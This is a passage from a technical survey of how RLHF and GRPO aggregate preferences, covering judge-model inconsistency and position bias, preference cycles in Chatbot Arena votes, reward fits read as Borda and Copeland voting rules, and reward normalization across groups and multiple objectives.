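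A second measure in the same paper does separate the judges. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each win rate in a triple from the other two, then takes the difference between the predicted and actual rates. The average difference was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This is a version of the loop test, so it detects departures from Bradley–Terry whether or not they form a cycle. It also averages over individual calls, so position bias raises it.

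### Reversals when the responses swap places

GPT-4-Turbo also had considerable position bias. In the triple of close models, swapping the two responses reversed its preference on 38 to 41% of instructions, depending on the pair. All three preferences stayed the same after the swap on only 217 of the 805 instructions. Of the 23 cycles, one occurred on those 217 instructions (0.5%) and 22 on the other 588 (3.7%). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, at least one of the three preferences reversed on more than 96% of instructions.

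Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of inconsistency but not the only one, because some inconsistency remains on instructions where swapping the order of the answers reversed no preference. With the standard prompt and closely matched models, only one such instruction was inconsistent. The evidence is slightly stronger with a prompt that asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason and follow a checklist, where five of 268 were inconsistent. The comparison also doesn't isolate position bias, because instructions on which all three preferences survive a swap probably have larger differences in quality, which should produce fewer cycles whatever the cause.

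Reversals were less common for GPT-4o in tests by Wang and colleagues. When it reasoned before choosing, swapping the order of the two responses changed its preference by an average of 0.09 on RewardBench and 0.11 on MT-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 1. These preferences were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so roughly 9% and 11% of its verdicts must have reversed. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller judge, the average changes were 0.36 and 0.31. RewardBench pairs a good response with a worse one, which should make reversals rarer than in Xu and colleagues' comparisons of closely matched models.

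Asking a judge to reason first can reduce reversals but increase cycles. On the close models, reasoning cut GPT-4-Turbo's reversals to 28–30% but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47, while a checklist without reasoning left the number of cycles at 23. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning also made both judges less consistent, although it often made them more accurate at choosing between two responses. A possible explanation is that reasoning pushes individual verdicts towards 0 or 1. If the verdicts for the two orders then conflict, their average is almost exactly one half, and a tiny difference decides the winner.

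When Xu and colleagues compared the 20 models by their win rates over all the instructions, using both orders and repeated calls, none of the 1,140 triples still formed a cycle. When they used one randomly chosen call per comparison, they found at least one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

Even without cycles, the rankings changed with the choice of baseline. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline model. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the choice of baseline could not change the order. Some of the changes may be noise, because closely matched models can easily swap places.

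### Combining verdicts before or after choosing a winner

Wang and colleagues also measured how the rate of inconsistent triples depends on the method of combining the two orders. One method takes the judge's verdict in each order and declares a tie if they disagree. The other averages the two probabilities and then picks the winner. The results on MT-Bench were:

| Judge | Verdict in each order first | Probabilities averaged first |
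|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without reasoning | 21.8% | 2.3% |

Much of the gap between the two columns must come from ties, because Wang and colleagues count a triple as inconsistent if A beats B and B ties with C but A fails to beat C. Averaging first almost never gives an exact tie, so the right-hand column is closer to a rate of true cycles. Both columns use the same calls to the judge, so a developer can remove most of the inconsistency without extra calls by keeping the probabilities instead of the labels, if the judge's interface exposes them.

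Scoring responses one at a time can still produce a cycle if the scores are random. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 9, and gives A a score of 2, 4 or 9, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. If a developer draws one score for each response and compares them, A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. All three average 5, so comparing averages would give a tie. Wang and colleagues tested the rule that the response more likely to get the higher score wins, and found it inconsistent on at most 0.6% of triples for either judge. These judges' score distributions seldom have the shape needed to produce a cycle.

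### Cleaning a judge's training data with graphs

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure, 68% with Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, as the judge, but it measures something different. For each AlpacaEval question, they drew a graph whose nodes were seven models' responses. They linked two responses one way if the judge preferred the same one in both presentation orders, and both ways, meaning a tie, if the two orders gave different results. The 68% is the share of responses that belong to a group of three or more in which a path of links leads from every response to every other, excluding groups made up entirely of ties.

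A single tie can raise this share to 100%. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that its two orders disagree about the best and the worst, which makes that pair a tie. A path then runs down the ranking from the best to the worst and back through the tie, so all seven responses belong to one group. But 20 of the 21 pairs fit the ranking, and none of the 35 triples is a cycle. Five triples (14%) would count as inconsistent under Xu and colleagues' rule with a tie band. The 68% therefore shows that this judge does not usually rank seven responses cleanly, but its judgments could still contain very few cycles.

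The measure is more useful for comparing judges under the same procedure. Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max to label comparisons between responses from 14 other models, then trained a smaller judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on those labels. For a second version, they ranked the responses within each group of responses with inconsistent labels by the number of rivals each beat or tied with, and dropped every label that contradicted the ranking before training. This ranking method is close to Copeland's rule, except that a tie earns a full point instead of half.

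Cleaning removed about 20% of the labels and reduced the share of responses in tangled groups from 64.3% to 50.5%, averaged over five training sets and five test sets. To check that the improvement did not come from using less data, Yu and colleagues also removed 20% of the labels at random. On matching training and test sets, the share averaged 60% after random removal, about the same as with no removal, and 47% after cleaning.

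The improvement may come more from reduced position bias than from fewer cycles. When the judge's two verdicts on a pair disagree, the cleaning keeps at most one of them, so the new judge is trained on fewer examples of a preference that depends on the order in which the answers appear. Fewer reversals lead to fewer ties and fewer tangled groups, even if true cycles are as common as before. Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, which is some evidence that the cleaning did no harm, but the gain is small compared with the large drop in measured inconsistency.

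### Is it noise around one ranking?

None of these rates comes with a test of whether noise around a single ranking would produce as much inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) ran such a test on seven open models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared every pair within four sets of 50 items. Two sets had correct answers (which US city has the larger population, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on such choices.

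Each set has 1,225 pairs. The models saw each pair in both orders and under four wordings of the question, with repeated samples, and random labels identified the items. Chawla and colleagues then sorted the items by Borda score and measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For items i, j and k in descending order of Borda score, the violation is

max(P(i beats j), P(j beats k)) − P(i beats k)

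or zero if this is negative. In the version of the three-response example without a cycle, the violation is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

To test whether noise could explain the violations, they estimated a curve that converts the gap between two items' Borda scores into a win probability. They required only that the curve rise with the gap, so it covers Bradley–Terry and any other model that adds independent noise of a common kind to fixed scores. The actual violations were significantly larger than those in comparisons simulated from the curve for nearly all combinations of model and item set. When they repeated the test within a single wording and a single order, the result was significant in every combination (p < 0.01), so differences in wording or order don't explain the violations.

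This is good evidence that the choices aren't just noise around one ranking, but it doesn't show how often cycles occur, because the test also detects violations that don't form a cycle. With this many comparisons, even small violations can produce a statistically significant result. Some of the violations did form real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

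Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent orderings, as a panel of voters would. They fitted a mixture in which the model first picks ordering k at random and then chooses item i over item j with probability

a/2 + (1 − a) / (1 + exp(−(θ(i) − θ(j))))

where θ gives the scores in that ordering and a is the share of choices made by a coin flip. They also estimated an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. It ranged from 1.0 to 4.9, and the mixture often predicted held-out choices better than one ordering did.

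The mixture of orderings does not explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and item set, the effective number of orderings was 1.00. A single ordering with coin flips cannot violate strong transitivity, so something else must have caused the violations there. The factual questions are also hard to reconcile with reading the orderings as competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about four orderings for half-lives and three for city populations, although each set has one correct order. Those orderings seem more likely to reflect different partial memories or rules of thumb than different values.

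### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing's evidence of cyclic patterns in human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, read responses from two models and vote for the better one. The data contain 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of the comparisons) and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

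The Hodge decomposition splits log-odds into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part, and the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Random variation in a finite number of votes would also produce a cyclic part. To estimate its size, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and simulated 2,000 new sets from it, each with the same number of votes per pair as the real data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. A share of 4.2% or more would appear by chance about 0.8% of the time.

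The result depends on how the analysis treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides raises the p-value to 0.06, and the effect is no longer significant if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. If ties are excluded, the effect remains significant with a minimum of 50 decisive votes (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Among prompt types, coding had the largest cyclic share, 8.1% compared with 4.5% expected from noise, and mathematics showed no excess. This would fit Xing's theory that cycles come from uneven attention, since code is hard to evaluate, but the coding result has a p-value of 0.088.

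Even if the effect is real, it is small. Predicting votes with the best scalar reward instead of the true probabilities adds an estimated 0.0013 bits of prediction error per comparison, after correcting for noise. In the three-response example, the increase is about 0.12 bits, nearly a hundred times as much. The votes combine different prompts and people, and only 74 of the 496 possible pairs of models had enough votes. Cyclic patterns within a single prompt could be more or less common.

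A cyclic share of 4.2% could come from data with no cycles, so it also doesn't mean that 4.2% of triples are cycles. The version of the three-response example without a cycle still has a cyclic share of 40%.

### Do models that can represent cycles predict better?

If cycles were a large part of human preference, a reward model able to represent them should predict human choices better than a scalar one. The General Preference Model gives each response a list of numbers, v, instead of a single reward, and scores a pair as

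score(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

The fixed matrix W is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. The score replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model needs to process each response only once, whereas a judge that reads two responses together must process every pair.

If each response is represented by a two-number vector of length 1, it is a point on a circle, and the score is the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle. The angle from each to the next is 120 degrees, so the score is 0.87 and each beats the next 70% of the time. No fourth response can beat all three, because a response beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and three evenly spaced points don't fit in a half-circle.

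Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that the model needs more than two numbers per response to represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. They also prove that for any fixed number, some cycles leave no room for such a response. A reward model clearly needs to handle this case, where one good answer beats several mediocre ones that form a cycle. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward r:

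score(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

A response with a high enough reward beats all the others, regardless of the second part. In a test with artificial preferences that contained a cycle and a dominant response, HRC learned both and was more accurate than a General Preference Model that used four numbers per response. The General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle when it used only two.

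For real preferences, Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on Skywork's collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They then tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. The scores are averages over six subjects:

| Reward model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
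| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, 2 numbers and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| HRC, 4 numbers and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The ability to represent cycles did not help the General Preference Model on Llama-3.1-8B. HRC beat Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons, which is mildly encouraging, but the largest gain was 1.7 points. The subjects have between 102 and 495 prompts each, so the standard error of one average score is about 1.2 points. Comparing models on the same prompts estimates the difference more precisely but does not remove variation between training runs.

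Changes unrelated to cycles had effects of a similar size. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the constraint that fixes the length of v raised the larger HRC model's score from 70.67% to 71.25%, above every model in the table, but lowered the smaller model's score from 70.95% to 69.98%. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's advantage on prompts with several equally correct answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scored 74.51% on these prompts and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%, a difference of one prompt in 102. HRC also scored more than four points lower in mathematics and almost four points higher in both factual accuracy and focus.

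HRC's two parts don't show how cyclic the training data were, either. They separate ranking from cycles cleanly only if the lists v average to zero over all responses. Huang and colleagues found averages of 0.13 and −0.51 in a trained model, and they acknowledge that the second part may have learned some of the ranking.

These accuracies are weak evidence about how common cycles are. RewardBench 2 marks some answers as correct and others as wrong, and a single score can always rank the correct ones above the wrong ones. A model could therefore represent human cycles perfectly and score no higher on this test. A better test would hold out one comparison from each triple of responses to the same prompt and check whether a model that can represent cycles predicts it more accurately than Bradley–Terry does.

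### Why the rates are not comparable

The choice of responses can affect the inconsistency rate as much as the choice of judge. With probabilities averaged over both response orders and no written reasoning, GPT-4o was inconsistent on 0.3% of triples on MT-Bench and 2.0% on Nectar. Nectar has seven responses per prompt, and Wang and colleagues also let GPT-4o choose among five grades of preference there, including a tie. The same judge will have a higher rate in a study that samples close responses or allows more ties.

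Combining results across prompts can hide cycles or create them. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C on 97% of prompts and has a cycle on the other 3%, the overall win rates contain no cycle. But if each of the rankings of Condorcet's three voters occurs on a third of the prompts, the overall win rates form a cycle although no single prompt has one. Xu and colleagues' comparison of models across all instructions and Xing's analysis of votes both combine prompts. For group-based training, the relevant figure is the rate of cycles within individual prompts.

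Even a low rate of cycles per triple can matter for a group, because a group of eight rollouts contains 56 triples. At GPT-4-Turbo's rate of 2.9% for close models, the average group would contain 1.6 cycles. At GPT-4o's 0.3%, it would contain about 0.2. The overlap between triples doesn't affect these averages, but they assume that rollouts from a single model produce cycles as often as responses from different models. Rollouts from a single model are usually more alike, which probably makes cycles more common. Both judges are also much weaker than current models, and a stronger judge might find real differences where these were close to guessing.

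## The voting rules inside scalar rewards and score-based advantages

Developers who fit a scalar reward model to annotators' choices are in effect running an election, with the annotators as voters. The training algorithm aggregates again when it turns a group's rewards into advantages. This step preserves the order of the rollouts when there is only one reward, but when there are several, such as correctness and length, it is another election, with the rewards as voters.

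### A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score

Halpern and colleagues prove this for an idealised fit to a single prompt. They assume that the developers know the true preference probabilities and that the reward model can give each response any reward. Let D(y) be the probability of response y in the distribution that supplies the comparisons, where each comparison takes two independent draws. Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the Bradley–Terry probability is σ(r(y) − r(z)). When r(y) rises slightly, the average log loss changes at the rate

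D(y) × Σ D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)]

where the sum runs over all responses z. At the best fit this rate is zero for every y, so

Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) × P(y beats z)

The right side is y's Borda score against D, where comparing y with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y. It depends on y only through r(y) and always increases with r(y), so the rewards must rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, including ties. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

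The fit matches every response's average win rate, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong. In the three-response example, it predicts that A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, which is the average of the true rates, 80% and 40%.

The distribution D affects the result as well as the preferences. The table gives the Borda scores in the three-response example when the comparisons come from different mixtures of the same three responses:

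| Source of comparisons | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 | A |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.56 | C |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.35 | A |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | B |

When one response makes up most of the data, the response that beats it gets the highest reward. Duplicates can change a Borda ranking for the same reason. Reward models usually learn from responses that an earlier model wrote. To the extent that the theorem carries over, reward models rank the current model's rollouts by how well each would do against the earlier model's responses, not against the rest of the group.

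The proof requires independent draws. If developers compare some pairs more often than they would under independent draws, the function on the left side differs between responses. A response can then have a lower win rate but a higher reward, for example because it was compared with stronger responses. The proof also requires the best rewards to be finite, which fails if one response wins all its comparisons. A small penalty on the squared size of the rewards keeps them finite. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the penalty only adds another increasing term to the left side, so the order still follows the Borda scores.

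Borda's rule favours responses that do reasonably well against all the others. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and mention the old complaint that this rewards blandness. The rule can also pick a different winner from the response that a majority ranks first. Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of 60% of annotators and the Condorcet winner. But B's Borda score is 0.7 and A's is 0.6, because all five annotators prefer B to C. The fitted rewards predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but only 40% of the annotators prefer B to A.

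### Majority labels turn the rule into Copeland's

Developers can avoid that outcome by replacing the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Every probability in the equation above then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats, which is its Copeland score, apart from ties. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this method Copeland RLHF. In the example with five annotators, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward. In the three-response example, each response has one win and all the rewards are equal.

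With majority labels, a Condorcet winner wins every comparison, so its optimal reward is infinite. The penalty on reward size therefore matters more here, because it keeps the rewards finite. The penalized rewards follow the Copeland order.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already use majority labels. Xiao and colleagues argue that others do so by accident, because they have only one annotator label each pair. Each recorded preference is then 0 or 1, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever the recorded labels contain one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well despite failing many tests from voting theory.

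The explanation is weak if the goal is to represent a population, since one annotator's label may not match the majority's preference. Suppose that, for each pair, one of the five annotators is drawn at random to label it. The labels make A the Condorcet winner 36% of the time and B 40% of the time, and form a cycle the other 24%. B is therefore the most likely winner, even though most of the annotators rank A first. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts and cannot memorise each label, so it probably averages them to some extent, which would bring its rewards closer to the Borda ranking again.

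Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. Xiao and colleagues themselves propose that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the model should produce it 60% of the time. A reward fitted to majority labels lacks the information needed to do this, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward contains it when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences.

### When the reward model cannot fit every ranking

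Real reward models compute each response's reward from its features, so changing one response's reward changes others. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the developers fit only the weights. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a wide class of other convex losses, can contradict a unanimous preference.

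Suppose the features are detail and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In one group, which makes up 70% of the annotators, people value a response at 10 × detail − warmth. The others value it at warmth − detail. The last column gives the best linear Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted reward |
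|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | −100 | 0.66 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | −0.01 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| S | 0 | 100 | −100 | 100 | −0.63 |

Everyone prefers Q to R, but R has the higher reward. The comparisons involving P and S largely determine the weights, because those responses differ from the others by about 100 points. These comparisons give detail a small positive weight and warmth a negative weight of similar size. Q and R differ by only a few points, so even a unanimous preference between them has little effect on the fit. Either group's own weights would put Q above R. The 70% group's weights would also match the majority on all six pairs, so a linear reward can express the majority ranking even though this fit does not produce it. An unrestricted fit would rank Q above R, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score.

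More flexible rewards don't remove the problem in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to rewards that are polynomials of limited degree. They also proved that unanimity holds if the differences between compared responses point equally in all directions, but majority preferences can still lose even then. Developers often train the features along with the weights, a case that neither result covers directly.

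*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) describes a linear rule that respects both unanimous preferences and a consistent majority ranking. The rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining responses in order of Copeland score and accepts the first one that some linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule needs more information than majority labels, because Ge and colleagues proved that no rule using only majority preferences can guarantee that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences.

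The rule fails if no linear reward satisfies all the unanimous preferences. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses whose single feature is 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so four of the six possible rankings are out of reach. Their remedy is to give each response its own correction:

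reward = weighted sum of features + correction

The method first drops enough majority preferences to break any cycles, but never drops a unanimous one. A linear program (an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently) then finds the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect all unanimous preferences and the remaining majority preferences. This total measures how far the features are from being able to express what people want.

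The corrections are of no use for new responses, which don't have any. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a cost for each preference that the weighted sum gets wrong by itself, then deploy only the weights. They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The table shows how many preferences each linear reward reversed, averaged over random sets of 500 questions:

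| Method | Unanimous preferences | Majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Added cost for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These rates were measured on the same preferences the methods were fitted to, and the weighted sums had 768 features, so the improvement may be much smaller for new responses. The 2.24% is still a useful estimate of how often a linear fit overrules unanimity on real data. This error seems to be occasional, and overruling majorities is much more common.

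### What happens to one reward inside the group

Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation both preserve the order of the rollouts, so the advantages keep the ranking from the reward model's voting rule. Subtracting the mean also preserves the gaps between rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales them by a factor that depends on the whole group.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how much the division changes each prompt's weight when a checker marks each rollout right or wrong. If k of K rollouts are right, the standard deviation is

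s = √(k(K − k)) / K

The update moves the model towards the right rollouts and away from the wrong ones. Its size is proportional to s if the advantages are divided by s, and to s² if they aren't. With eight rollouts, an even split gives 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without, while a single right answer gives 0.33 and 0.11. The division therefore raises the weight of a prompt with one right answer from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt. A group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong has no effect with or without the division.

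For large groups, the division changes the algorithm's objective from the average success rate p over prompts to the average of 2 × arcsin(√p), as Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed. A one-point improvement on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on a prompt it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, the division raises the hardest and easiest problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. If prompts are voters, as in Lanctot and colleagues' scheme, the division gives more votes to the prompts with the most one-sided results.

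Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that the AdamW optimizer makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the rewards. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling every reward changes little. AdamW can't undo the effect of the standard deviation in the same way, because prompts in one batch have different standard deviations.

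With two rollouts per prompt, the one with the higher reward gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.001 or by 10. A response's expected advantage is therefore its probability of beating a second rollout from the current model minus its probability of losing to it.

This division can bring cycles back if a judge's scores are random. In the earlier example of three responses whose random scores have the same average, mean-centred advantages are equal on average for all three. With two rollouts and division, A has an average advantage of 1/9 against B, and so does B against C and C against A. This happens because division changes the rule from comparing average scores to counting wins.

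### Where GRPO settles with one reward

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which response probabilities GRPO leaves unchanged once training has settled. They ignore clipping and assume that the model can set the probability of each response freely. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y under the model and π_ref(y) its probability under the fixed reference copy. Let A(y) be y's expected advantage when the other K − 1 rollouts come from the current model. GRPO maximises

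Σ π(y) × A(y) − β × penalty

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The penalty is the average of ρ − ln(ρ) − 1, with ρ = π_ref(y) / π(y), over rollouts from the model that generated the group. Call that model π_old. The probabilities must sum to one, so at a maximum the derivative with respect to π(y) equals the same constant λ for every response that keeps a positive probability:

A(y) − β × π_old(y) × [1/π(y) − π_ref(y)/π(y)²] = λ

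When training has settled, π_old and π are the same, which leaves

A(y) − β × [1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)] = λ

Multiplying by π(y) and summing over the responses eliminates the β terms, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. So λ is the average advantage. This is zero, because the advantages in every group sum to zero. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

The corresponding result for standard RLHF is

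π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Both formulas raise the probability of a response, relative to the reference, by more when its reward is higher. If the reward came from an idealised Bradley–Terry fit, the responses with the highest Borda scores gain most in either case. The amounts can be very different, though, because the exponential formula uses the reward itself and GRPO's uses an advantage that depends on the model's own probabilities.

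Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the better one has a probability of 10% under the reference model. Set β to 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a popular training library. The table gives the better answer's final probability:

| Difference in reward | Exponential weighting | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
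| 0.1 | 57.5% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

GRPO treats a trivial difference in reward the same as a large one, because it divides by the standard deviation. Noise in the rewards weakens this effect for groups of two. If the better answer gets the higher reward only 60% of the time, its final probability is 82%. But if a reward model consistently scores one answer 0.01 higher for no meaningful reason, GRPO will train the policy to give that answer almost every time.

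The drift penalty also contributes to the difference from standard RLHF. DeepSeek's researchers designed it to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the reference. Its value is a good estimate, but its gradient matches that of the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the gradient and dropping the division by the standard deviation together restore the exponential formula, with rewards multiplied by (K − 1)/K. In runs with no drift penalty, such as those for Nemotron 3.5 Super, nothing in this idealised objective stops the model from putting all its probability on the highest-reward response.

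### Several rewards as voters

When there are several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up for each rollout, then subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the totals over the whole batch. The last step doesn't change the ranking of the rollouts.

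The two methods can favour different rollouts. Suppose rollouts X, Y and Z score (1, 4), (0, 6) and (0, 0) on two rewards:

| Rollout | Rewards | Sum | GRPO advantage | First reward, normalized | Second reward, normalized | GDPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.51 | 1.41 | 0.27 | 1.68 |
| Y | 0, 6 | 6 | 0.89 | −0.71 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.40 | −0.71 | −1.34 | −2.04 |

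GRPO reinforces Y most because the second reward has a much wider range and dominates the sum. GDPO reinforces X most because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation. This amounts to using a weighted sum, in which one point of the first reward here counts as much as about 5.3 points of the second. X leads Y by one point on the first reward and trails by two on the second, so X comes out ahead under this weighting. A developer using GRPO could get the same order by multiplying the first reward by any number above 2.

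GRPO and GDPO therefore differ mainly in what sets the weights. With GRPO, the weights come from the reward scales the developer chose, deliberately or not. With GDPO, they depend on how much each reward varies within the group, so the other rollouts can affect which of two rollouts ranks higher. A reward that barely varies gets a large weight. If one of 16 rollouts fails a format check, its normalized format score is −3.87. If half of them fail, each failure scores −1.

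Liu, Dong and colleagues emphasize a different problem, which is that adding rewards before normalizing them can give different situations the same advantages. In a group of two with two pass-or-fail rewards, suppose one rollout fails both checks. GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it passes one check or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both. GDPO does not, however, separate three rollouts with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one check and (0, 0, 1) on the other, as they claim. Each rollout passes exactly one check, so its two normalized rewards are equal and opposite and sum to zero.

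*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about continuous rewards for image captions. It proves that, when the competing rollouts are fixed, GRPO gives the same advantage to all combinations of rewards with the same total, while GDPO can give them different advantages. But any rule that reduces several rewards to one number has to treat some combinations as equal. GDPO equates different combinations than GRPO does, and whether its choice is better depends on what the developer wants.

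### How well separate normalization works

Liu, Dong and colleagues first compared the methods on tool use. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% | 39.20% | 81.64% |
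| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so weighting format more heavily might have helped GRPO too. A version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.26% accuracy on the smaller model but never produced the correct format. Given the same rewards, this version ranks the rollouts in a group as ordinary GRPO does. Its failure must therefore come from the size of the updates and the balance between prompts, so the voting rule isn't the only thing that matters.

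In mathematics, the two rewards were each 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five test sets, GDPO had higher accuracy than GRPO in ten of 15 comparisons, lower accuracy in four, and the same in one. It had fewer overlong answers in all 15. That would fit GDPO's heavy penalty for rare failures, such as a single overlong rollout in a group of 16.

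GDPO's largest accuracy advantage over GRPO was on AIME, a difficult math competition. The smallest model scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. For all three models, both methods made answers much shorter but lowered AIME accuracy, and GDPO lowered it less. On coding problems with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO's had slightly fewer bugs and were less often too long.

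Changing the rewards' weights did not reliably change their priority. When Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, the number of overlong answers barely changed. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. This raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME with a 7B model from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. In voting terms, the length reward no longer counts as a vote on wrong answers, so being short can't compensate for being wrong.

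### Using only the comparisons on which the rewards agree

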